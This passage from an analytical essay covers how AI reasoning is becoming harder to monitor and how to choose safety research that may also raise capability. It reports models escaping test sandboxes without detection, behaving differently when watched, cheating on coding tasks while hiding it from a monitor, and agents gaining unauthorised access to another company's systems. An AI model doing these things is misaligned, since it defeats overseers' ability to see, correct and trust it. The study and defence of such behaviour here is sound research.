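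OpenAI disputed the report. It said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models do, but that this was unintentional and the model wasn't thinking in a hidden layer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that models' thoughts would continue to get harder to monitor.

According to a later post on LessWrong, The Information's report described Astra as a *looped Transformer*, which sends information through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. In the earlier example, one pass through the layers handled 50 dependent steps. A model that made four passes before each fragment could handle 200, so it could solve a problem of that length without any written working. This design would give a company more capability for the same number of layers but leave an overseer with less to read. Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to weigh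 this kind of choice. OpenAI's denial leaves it unclear whether the company faced that choice with Astra.

If OpenAI's explanation is right, it isn't very comforting. A company can decline to use a technique that it knows will hide a model's reasoning, but if the reasoning shrinks unintentionally, the company finds out only after training the model. By then, giving up the capability means giving up the whole investment.

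*Astra is hard to monitor* praised much of what OpenAI had disclosed but argued that the company was playing down how much monitorability it had lost. OpenAI held that monitoring is an extra layer of protection and that the main safeguard is the model's alignment. That order of priorities is reasonable if a company can establish how well aligned its models are, but chain-of-thought monitoring has been one of the main ways to do so. OpenAI itself called the reasoning text important for understanding misalignment. If the text becomes less informative, the company also has less reason to be confident in its models' alignment.

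Over the summer, OpenAI agents had gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Suspicious Minds*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) start from this and similar incidents. They argue that advances in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI systems, because losing monitorability undermines accountability. Sydney Von Arx, an AI safety researcher, told Axios that the lack of insight into models' reasoning was a bigger deal than the Hugging Face break-in.

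### Which capability gains reduce monitorability

Two months after the release, OpenAI published a broader study of the causes. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked at four parts of a model's development:

- its first training on large amounts of text, called pretraining;
- its architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers and connections;
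- reinforcement learning;
- the use of training data that other models wrote.

The researchers used two indirect measures, controllability and how well a model solves problems without written reasoning. A model that can solve problems without writing out its reasoning has less need to reason in the text. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improved performance without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase controllability. The researchers called both measures imperfect, but concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

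The result for pretraining is the most troubling, because it concerns ordinary progress rather than an unusual technique. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and researchers measure success by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. If the model gives the correct next fragment a probability of p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, its perplexity is

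(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n).

A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, while a better predictor that always gives it one in three has a perplexity of 3. Developers have been trying to lower perplexity since before chain of thought existed, and they don't do it to make models less transparent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected evidence from several sources that lower perplexity goes with better performance without written reasoning. The post calls on all leading companies to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI had done. A correlation of this kind doesn't show how much of the new ability a model would use to avoid writing things down. A model may be able to solve a problem silently and still explain its work, as people do. But the argument from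 working memory was reassuring because the model had no choice, and as perplexity falls that argument covers fewer tasks.

OpenAI's results on reinforcement learning differ. The March 2026 study found that controllability fell sharply in a small open model during training on mathematics, while the November study found that reinforcement learning could raise it. Both can be true, because mathematics problems don't reward a model for controlling the style of its working, but more varied tasks may. Current models go through many kinds of training, so the November result is probably the better guide to them. For the same reason, the December 2025 finding that reinforcement learning did little harm to monitorability should count for less when a company changes its training.

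In these findings, capability research reduces a safety property as a side effect, which is the reverse of the usual worry about capability externalities. The more general an improvement is, the harder it is for a developer to refuse it. A company can stop rewarding the chain of thought without giving up much, but it can hardly stop improving its base models and remain competitive.

### The British test results

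The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests leading models before their release. In May 2026 it published a report on how oversight might get harder. Jordan Taylor, who works there, wrote at the time in a personal capacity that overseers could usually catch models that deliberately did bad things, though this might be because the task was still easy.

By December the institute had measurements, and in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

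One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working, with difficulty given as the estimated time a strong competition-level student would need. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. Imprecision in the estimates alone is unlikely to explain a nearly sevenfold rise.

The implications for monitoring depend on how closely planning resembles mathematics. If the resemblance is close, a model could work out a scheme that would take a clever student half an hour without leaving any trace of it in the text. Many tasks that companies give to agents take a skilled person much longer than 40 minutes, and a model would probably still have to write down a good part of its planning for those. But a harmful step within a long task may need very little thought.

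The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still had difficulty doing it over tens of thousands of words. That agrees with OpenAI's finding in March that models lose control of their text as it gets longer. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't measure how often models leave things out without being told to.

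A different experiment used a monitor that saw only a model's actions. The researchers put models in simulated *sandboxes*, closed environments that limit what a model can reach, and asked them to get out. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 percent of attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, succeeded without setting off an alarm. The figure was below 15 percent for earlier models and 32 percent for a newer model, whose developer the institute didn't name.

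The 45 percent excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. Out of 100 runs, the model made about 36 attempts and escaped unnoticed in about 16 of them. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions. The refusals are only partly reassuring, because a model that refuses an instruction to escape might still do something similar when a task seems to call for it.

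This monitor didn't read the reasoning, so the experiment is not evidence that chain-of-thought monitoring has failed. It does make the loss of readable reasoning more serious, because developers might hope to watch actions instead when the text tells them little, and that fallback is also getting weaker in the easiest setting. Models also sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them, according to 凤凰网. The institute considers monitoring still useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

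AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) notes that developers now typically have one leading AI agent check another by reviewing both its actions and its reasoning. As models' written reasoning becomes less informative, a more capable monitor can make up for some of the loss, so the progress that causes the problem may also help to address it. It is hard to tell how much this helps. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

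### Training for informative reasoning

Until late 2026, the usual advice was to protect a model's reasoning by not training it directly. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that developers can do better by training for monitorability, provided they don't reward the text for scoring well with a monitor. Earlier attempts to reward models when a monitor judged them accurately had produced only small and inconsistent gains.

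Their method rewards reasoning for being informative about the output that follows it. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question, each with its own output. For each output, the training procedure compares how likely it is after its own reasoning with how likely it is on average across all the chains of thought. In simplified form,

reward = [log(probability after its own reasoning) − log(average probability)] / length of the output.

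Suppose a model would give a certain answer with probability 0.8 after one chain of thought and 0.2 after another. The average is 0.5, so the first chain's reward, before dividing by length, is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. If the answer were equally likely after both, the reward would be log(1), or 0, so vague remarks that could lead to any answer receive no reward.

The training also concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, because a monitor that works well on average can still miss the worst cases. It penalises the model for changing which output follows from a given piece of reasoning. Without that penalty, the model could make its text informative by giving words private meanings, which would not help a human reader.

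Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose reasoning they had first made worse. In one experiment, they trained an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters to reason more briefly, which saves computing power but leaves out information a monitor might need. Another model then scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. The table shows the average scores on a science test (GPQA), a test of general knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) and the AIME mathematics problems. The retraining column is calculated from the share of the loss that the method recovered.

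| Test | Original model | After training for brevity | After retraining | Loss recovered | Length savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 3.79 | 3.48 | 3.66 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME | 3.87 | 3.63 | 3.69 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

The method preserved or improved performance on MMLU-Pro and AIME, but it lengthened the model's reasoning, undoing about 18 to 28 percent of the earlier reduction in length, depending on the test. It recovered a little over half of the lost monitorability on the test most like the training material and less than half on the other two, a weaker result than the paper's summary suggests with the phrase "most or all." The original loss was also small, at most about 0.3 points on a four-point scale.

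A second experiment more closely resembles the problem in Google's run. The researchers trained a much smaller model until it often cheated on programming tasks without revealing this in its reasoning. A monitor that read the reasoning caught only 1.4 percent of the cheating. After the new training, the monitor caught 37.4 percent, and false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent of honest cases. The retrained model also solved 48.6 percent of the tasks properly, more than the other versions did. Training the model only to write more raised detection to just 3.9 percent, so length doesn't explain the gain.

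Without the penalty for changing what the reasoning leads to, the monitor caught more of the cheating, 54.5 percent, but it also raised false alarms in 20.1 percent of honest cases. That version would do better on OpenAI's score (0.44 against 0.36), which multiplies the share of cheating caught by the share of honest cases correctly passed. Anwar and colleagues preferred the version with the penalty, and a company probably would too. If 100 programs in 10,000 involve cheating, the version with the penalty catches 37 of them and raises about 390 false alarms. The version without it catches about 55 but raises nearly 2,000 false alarms that somebody has to check.

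The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately made worse. Monitors became better at predicting unsafe behaviour on three sets of tests, and the reasoning had more influence on the final answer. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in a summary also called *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add that the reasoning and the output became more consistent with each other.

These results count against a simple rule that developers should never put training pressure on the chain of thought. A model can avoid a penalty for writing about shortcuts by not mentioning them, whereas a reward for text that predicts the output encourages the model to include more information. But reasoning can predict an output without explaining it. A model that wrote its final answer at the start of its reasoning would score well and might reveal nothing to an overseer about its motives. The reasoning came to affect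 the answer more, which suggests that this wasn't the main effect, though a more capable model might find this easier way to earn the reward.

The researchers point out that training can make the monitor more accurate in two ways. It can lead a model to reveal what it was already doing, or to replace that behaviour with something different that is easier to predict. A company that trains its models this way and then sees fewer alarms has to find out whether the model has really changed. For programming tasks, it can do this with tests that the model has never seen.

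The difficulty that OpenAI and AISI measured remains. The method encourages a model to write informative reasoning, and it didn't noticeably change how well the model could control its text. A model that can solve a 40-minute problem silently could still do so after such training, and Anwar and colleagues accept that no training objective can guarantee that it won't. Their largest model was also far weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so the benefits and drawbacks of the same training are unknown for the models whose reasoning is getting harder to read.

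## Choosing research when safety and capability overlap

The training that Anwar and colleagues used to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor also left a small model better at honest programming. Safety researchers disagree about whether a gain like that should count for a project or against it. They have proposed four rules for choosing what to work on:

- *Avoid side effects*: leave alone safety work that also raises general capability.
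- *Seek double gains*: prefer work that improves both, because developers will adopt it.
- *Weigh each risk*: forget the labels and judge a project by what it does to particular risks.
- *Follow the users*: ask who will use the result, and what they will do with it.

### Avoiding side effects

In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika asked safety researchers to show that their methods improve safety more than capability, and advised the more cautious ones to avoid advancing capabilities at all. They argued that capability research already has plenty of people, so a safety researcher who needs a more capable model can wait for someone else to build it and meanwhile work on the many important problems that don't need one. Hendrycks has pointed out elsewhere that, if the existing trend continued, even an image classifier that never made a mistake would score only about 88 percent on a standard measure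 of anomaly detection, so further improvement would require work on anomaly detection itself.

In a later exchange with Paul Christiano, Hendrycks added that researchers should ideally compare the safety gained with the capability added, but that they are uncertain, face competitive pressure, and tend to believe that the work they already want to do is justified. He therefore wanted a rule that people could check by measurement, even if a perfect calculation would sometimes allow more research than the rule would.

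Christiano thought this rule would make researchers give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He compared two projects that take the same labour. The harmless one produces 1 unit of safety and no capability, and the mixed one produces 10 units of safety and 1 of capability. He would value each at roughly

safety progress − X × acceleration,

where X is the harm of one unit of acceleration, measured in units of safety. The harmless project is worth 1 and the mixed one is worth 10 − X, so the mixed one is better unless X is greater than 9.

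Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted to improve the ratio of safety to capability instead. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* also recommends this. It describes RLHF as both an alignment technique and a capability technique, and says the fair criticism is that RLHF brings too much acceleration for the alignment it provides. By this measure, a project that doesn't advance capabilities beats every project that does, however little safety it adds. A ratio is a good guide if the field has decided how much acceleration it will tolerate and wants the most safety for it. If researchers' time is scarce, Christiano's subtraction is better, because it doesn't favour a project that achieves little just because it is harmless.

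It also matters how much safety research speeds up AI progress. Christiano guessed that if 10 percent of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored side effects, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. He thought that even adding 10 percent more capability researchers might speed it up by only 3 percent. Hendrycks had already cited InstructGPT, which he thought had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, and another participant replied to Christiano that unusually valuable ideas often come from people who worry about safety. A few projects can have a large effect even when the average is small, so Christiano's estimate is a better argument against applying the rule to everyone than against applying it to a project that seems likely to matter as much as RLHF did.

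The two also meant different things by capability. Christiano pointed out that unreliable and dishonest answers keep companies from selling AI for many purposes, so nearly any work that fixes these problems makes AI more valuable. Hendrycks counted only general abilities. For instance, making an image classifier harder to fool usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images, so he saw no externality there, even if customers would pay for the result. Hendrycks's definition suits someone who worries mainly about what models can do, but someone who worries about how much money flows into AI needs Christiano's.

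Christiano accepted a narrower rule that safety researchers shouldn't build larger models just to study safety problems sooner. Such work accelerates capabilities more because acceleration is its purpose. The easy discoveries will also still be there once others have built the models.

### Sorting research by its effects

A researcher can follow Hendrycks's rule only if she can tell which projects will raise capability. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, doubts that people can do this case by case. In *Defining alignment research* he argues that important discoveries tend to connect fields in ways nobody expected, as when physicists studying the motions of the stars arrived at laws that also govern objects on Earth. In a recent example, models trained to criticise other models' answers found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Such critics could help a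 safety team catch misbehaviour or a capability team clean up the data for its next model.

Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more of the existing research they will consider useless or harmful. Ngo thinks most machine-learning research is neither safety nor capability research, because it improves performance on narrow tasks and won't generalise very far.

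Ngo would look for two traits in research rather than try to predict its effects. The first is a focus on a model's worst behaviour rather than its average performance. The second is an effort to understand the model's internal workings, not only its behaviour. The 2023 experiments on process supervision do poorly on both, since they raised average scores in mathematics and didn't examine the model's internal workings. Approval-based training and monitoring do better on the first, because they are meant to prevent or catch cheating that may be rare.

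These traits are easier to check than distant consequences, but they don't guarantee that a project is harmless. Ngo puts the theory of how ideal agents reason at the alignment end of his scheme. But he notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on that theory, kept some of its research secret because it thought the work might advance capabilities. A reader who extended Ngo's scheme defended it by arguing that research at the opposite end is often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely to be enough to solve alignment, so it is the worse choice even if everything is partly dual-use.

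### How closely safety tests follow capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace this kind of argument with measurement. Hendrycks had the idea for the study. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as a safety gain, which a company can do by training a larger model and reporting that its safety scores went up.

They first needed a single number for general capability. They collected the results of 27 base models and 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and common sense, and analysed base and chat models separately:

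1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each test.
2. They rescaled every column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
3. They found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, which statisticians call the first principal component.
4. They multiplied each model's rescaled results by the weights and added them up.

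With only two tests that rise together, both weights would be about 0.71. A model 1.5 standard deviations above average on one test and 0.5 above on the other would then have a capability score of

0.71 × 1.5 + 0.71 × 0.5 ≈ 1.4.

In the study, chat models' scores ranged from −7.56 or lower, for a very small Qwen model, to 4.85 or higher, for a large Mixtral model. These scores alone accounted for about 71 percent of the variation among chat models across all twelve tests.

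Ren and colleagues then ranked the models on each safety test, scored so that higher always meant safer, and compared that ranking with the ranking by capability. Identical rankings have a correlation of 100 percent, and opposite rankings have a correlation of −100 percent. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is 90 percent. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low.

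| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
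| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attack text | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability, and a test's subject was a poor guide to whether its scores would. On a bias test called BBQ, the correlation with capability was 76.8 percent for questions with enough context to answer and −37.3 percent for those with too little. Scores rose with capability on tests of whether a model recognises moral considerations, but not on tests of how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest that this distinction may hold more widely, but warn against relying on it without measuring.

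Calibration shows how a reasonable measure can go wrong. The Brier score, where lower is better, combines calibration with accuracy. In a simplified form, for a model that always reports the same confidence, it is

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Suppose model A is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Model B is 80 percent confident and right 90 percent of the time, so it is less well calibrated, but its score is 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10. Anyone who used the Brier score to compare their calibration would wrongly pick model B. On a test of general knowledge, chat models' Brier scores had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone.

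### What the correlations can't settle

Ren and colleagues were especially critical of *scalable oversight*, the supervision of AI systems on work that people can't fully judge unaided. Researchers often use the benchmarks GPQA and QuALITY to study it, and scores on both closely track capability. Ren and colleagues concluded that many scalable-oversight methods repackage ways of making models better at answering questions. They added that researchers increasingly used the term for process-based feedback and better performance in mathematics.

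That is a fair criticism of anyone who reports a higher GPQA score as progress in oversight, but it doesn't follow that the methods themselves are capability research. The correlation is based on how well models answer the questions on their own. The test's designers wanted to study how people can get true answers from a system that knows more than they do. That experiment needs questions that a stronger model answers better than its overseer, so suitable questions should produce a high correlation.

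A correlation across models also can't show that one kind of research causes progress in the other. Suppose three models score 40, 60 and 80 on capability and 50, 65 and 80 on a safety test, so the scores are perfectly correlated. A new technique then adds 10 points to each model's safety score and nothing to its capability score. The correlation is still perfect, even though the technique improved only safety. A low correlation doesn't prove that safety research is harmless either, because the test may be noisy, or a technique that raises both scores may be too new to be in any of the models.

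Models also differ in many ways. A company with more computing power can train a more capable model and probably has more money for safety training, so its capability and safety scores could both rise without either causing the other. MT-Bench's correlation with computing power was 79.8 percent, about the same as its correlation with capability. Finding the cause requires an experiment that changes one thing, such as the small-scale comparison in which Lightman and colleagues kept the solutions the same and varied only the labels.

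Some researchers try to address this overlap by holding the model constant when they test a safety method. Ren and colleagues agree that this helps but doubt that the practice will last. Researchers who first studied image classifiers' robustness to blur and similar damage used measures that controlled for accuracy, but later researchers moved away from them. A test designed to separate safety from capability is harder to misuse.

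The study recommends working on problems that better models won't solve by themselves. All its models date from 2024 or earlier, before the reasoning models whose written thoughts became important for oversight, so the individual figures may have changed. But later findings from OpenAI and AISI suggest that monitorability is now one of the problems that get worse as models improve, like sycophancy and weapons knowledge. By the study's advice, monitoring therefore deserves more attention than process supervision in mathematics, where better models already make fewer mistakes.

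### Seeking double gains

AE Studio, a for-profit company that does alignment research, drew nearly the opposite conclusion in its 2024 essay on the negative alignment tax. It argued that the race to build more capable AI will continue whatever safety researchers do, so the best safety technique would be one that companies need in order to compete. Even companies that don't care about safety would then adopt it. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* makes a similar case to capability researchers, arguing that alignment is less crowded and can help them launch products. It lists process supervision among the topics that serve both aims.

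The essay's main evidence from process oversight turned out to be weak. It presented OpenAI's o1 as the strongest evidence so far that rewarding each step improves both capability and alignment, although OpenAI hadn't said whether it trained o1 that way.

A company can also adopt the part of a technique that improves capability without the part that improves safety. Another reader gave the example of an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. Checking whether the action will work makes the agent more capable, but a company can leave out the check on whether it is ethical, which takes a little longer. AE Studio accepted that small changes to a method could make it less safe, but still expected to find techniques whose safety and capability benefits come together. Such techniques would be very valuable, and the rule makes sense as a reason to look for them,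 but it is a much weaker reason to work on any technique that improves both scores today.

The more serious problem is that companies will pay for profitable work anyway. A reply under *Alignment and capabilities* advises people who want to reduce existential risk to avoid technical problems that others will almost certainly solve, either because many people are already succeeding at them or because nobody can build powerful AI without solving them. *thomasw's shortform* similarly recommends work that is both good and underincentivised. Process supervision in mathematics was a poor choice by this standard, since a capability team at OpenAI was already doing it. A safety researcher can add more by demonstrating a gain in both safety and capability that companies haven't noticed, and leaving them to develop it.

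### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

AE Studio supported its case with a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, described in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024). AE Studio recruited nearly all of them with a post on LessWrong and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents came from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and 18 percent said they helped lead an alignment organisation.

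Two of the statements concerned capability:

- "Alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done."
- "Advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals."

Respondents rated their agreement with each statement on a five-point scale, then predicted how the alignment community as a whole would answer. They generally disagreed with both statements but expected the community to see the two kinds of work as incompatible. This kind of misjudgment may be common. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also covers a parallel survey, in which about 250 effective altruists expected their community to rank AI risk and other existential risks as the most promising causes. The community actually ranked global health and animal welfare higher.

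Berg and colleagues suggested that alignment researchers think capability research is moving too fast for their own work to speed it up much. This is a plausible interpretation of the answers, but the respondents weren't relaxed about progress in general, since roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development.

A commenter objected that both statements are extreme. "Some probability" could mean one in a thousand, and "mutually exclusive" means no overlap, so even someone very worried about side effects could disagree with both. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves wrote that they did not mean to suggest safety research was at odds with capability research, so the survey rules out a view that hardly anyone holds. To learn whether researchers would follow Hendrycks's rule, AE Studio would have to ask about a tradeoff, such as whether they would pursue a project that makes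 deception much easier to detect but brings powerful AI forward by a month.

### Weighing each risk

Some researchers would stop asking whether a project counts as safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits instead of drawing arbitrary distinctions. thomasw would ask how likely OpenAI's alignment research is to reduce existential risk and whether people already have other incentives to do it, rather than whether it is "real alignment".

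A research project can reduce one risk and increase another, which a single label or safety score would hide. In scalable oversight, for example, more accurate feedback makes an AI system less likely to learn a wrong goal from its overseers' mistakes. But it also makes the system easier to sell, which may bring forward misuse, arms races and models that deceive their developers.

This way of choosing requires estimates that nobody can make with confidence, and it gives researchers the freedom that worried Hendrycks, who complained that they were getting away with asking others to trust their private calculations. The estimates must also account for how companies will respond. Suppose a company will release a system only if it puts the chance of disaster below 1 percent, and it currently puts that chance at 3 percent. Safety research lowers it to 0.8 percent, so the company releases the system.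 The system is much safer, but the public now faces a risk of 0.8 percent instead of none. If the company would have released it anyway, the same research reduces the public's risk from 3 percent to 0.8 percent.

Hendrycks and Mazeika took the worry about a false sense of safety seriously, but in 2022 they thought many companies did too little safety research for this to be the main problem. By 2026, leading companies were publishing long safety documents with each release, so the worry has become more relevant.

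### Following the users

Andrew Critch, who has worked on existential risk for many years, argues that no area of technical research is safe in itself. An obedient model will help someone build a dangerous one if asked. Interpretability tools help developers understand their models and so improve them faster. The methods that teach a model to refuse requests for weapons can also teach it to refuse questions that a government dislikes. Critch thinks that advances in alignment almost always shorten the time to powerful AI, because companies immediately use them to ship products and build tools for their own engineers. He doesn't think this is always bad, since a delay could also create an overhang of computing power. He wants researchers to think through who will use an idea and how.

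*Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* compares research to the technology tree in a strategy game, where each discovery unlocks others. Whether a discovery does more good than harm depends on what it unlocks and what people have already discovered. A method for checking reasoning might be harmless while models can't use it to improve themselves, but could greatly speed up capability gains once they can.

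Critch's advice is hard to apply because a researcher loses control of an idea when she publishes it, and often before. The people who developed RLHF in 2017, for example, could not reasonably have predicted ChatGPT. Critch admits he has no simple method. His advice is most useful when a researcher knows the few likely users of her work, as when she works at an AI company and can find out whether its training team will follow the safety team's recommendations.

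### Advice for the three forms of process oversight

| Rule | Process supervision | Approval-based training | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid side effects | Leave it alone unless reasoning improves more than accuracy | Pursue | Pursue |
| Seek double gains | Pursue for proofs, where it still helps performance | Pursue only where cheating makes the product worse | Low priority, except for finding faults in products |
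| Weigh each risk | Good against unsound mathematics, doubtful for agents | Good against cheating that takes several steps | Good against plans too long to work out silently |
| Follow the users | Depends on whether the team wants sound reasoning or higher scores | Depends on whether anyone will accept lower scores | Depends on whether the training team leaves the reasoning alone |

The rules differ most on approval-based training. It usually makes an agent less capable or leaves it about the same, so it is close to ideal for someone who wants to avoid side effects, while someone looking for double gains would mostly ignore it. But present demand is a poor guide to its value, because Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA for later systems whose cheating people might not be able to detect. A company could want it badly then and find that nobody had made it work on realistic tasks.

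The advice for process supervision also depends on the date. A researcher who wanted to improve both safety and capability would have had good reason to start grading reasoning steps in 2023 and to stop in 2025, except perhaps for proofs. A researcher avoiding side effects would have left the 2023 work to OpenAI's capability team and lost little, because the team did it without her. A researcher weighing particular risks would have changed her mind in 2026 about using step grades on agents, when Google reported that penalising a model's reasoning had concealed its use of shortcuts.

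Monitoring provides the clearest case for asking about users. Suppose two companies buy the same monitor. One uses it only to investigate suspicious behaviour. The other also lowers the model's reward whenever the monitor raises an alarm, and may end up with an agent that cheats without mentioning it, as Baker and colleagues did. The monitor is equally accurate at first in both companies, so measuring the monitor alone would not reveal the difference. A researcher who wants monitoring to help also has to consider how the buyer will use it in training.

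### What to publish

The rules give very different answers about whether OpenAI should have released PRM800K, its collection of step labels. Someone seeking double gains would publish everything, since a technique can't become standard if only one company has it. Someone avoiding side effects would keep the labels private, because they were better evidence of a gain in accuracy than of a gain in safety, and would publish only tests of whether the reasoning was sound. A researcher who follows the users might share the labels only with groups that study oversight. That restriction would protect very little if a rival could pay for its own labels, and it would deprive other outside researchers of a useful resource.

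Findings about monitorability are a harder case. When a company publishes which changes to a model make its reasoning less informative, overseers learn what to watch for. Competitors may also learn how to build a model that reasons silently, which can be cheaper to run. A company could reasonably publish how much monitorability fell and keep the details of the design private. Looking for research that improves both safety and capability doesn't lead to this option, because it offers little guidance on warnings that have no commercial value.

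Google's account of its accidental penalty is an easier case. It warns other developers about a mistake and gives them almost nothing that would make a model more capable, so even a very cautious researcher should want it public. The AI Futures Project's proposal that companies publish their safety work would cover both reports like this and methods like RLHF. Companies would still have to decide which parts to hold back, and they would have a commercial reason to call the most valuable parts dangerous.

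### The same dispute about laboratories

People also argue about whole companies in these terms. In November 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks co-founded, organised a statement whose signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Anthropic has long argued that powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, that some safety problems can be studied properly only in the most capable models, and that having such models gives a company more influence over how the industry behaves. Hendrycks and Mazeika rejected a similar argument in 2022. They doubted that any company could count on keeping a large lead, and thought that even if one could, putting more resources into safety research might reduce risk more. Christiano,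 who disagreed with Hendrycks about individual projects, also found the companies' reasons for scaling up unpersuasive. Anthropic is right that some research needs leading models, since nobody could have learned from a small open model how much GPT-6 Astra can work out silently. But AISI measured this without building a leading model, so the need for access doesn't by itself justify competing to build one.
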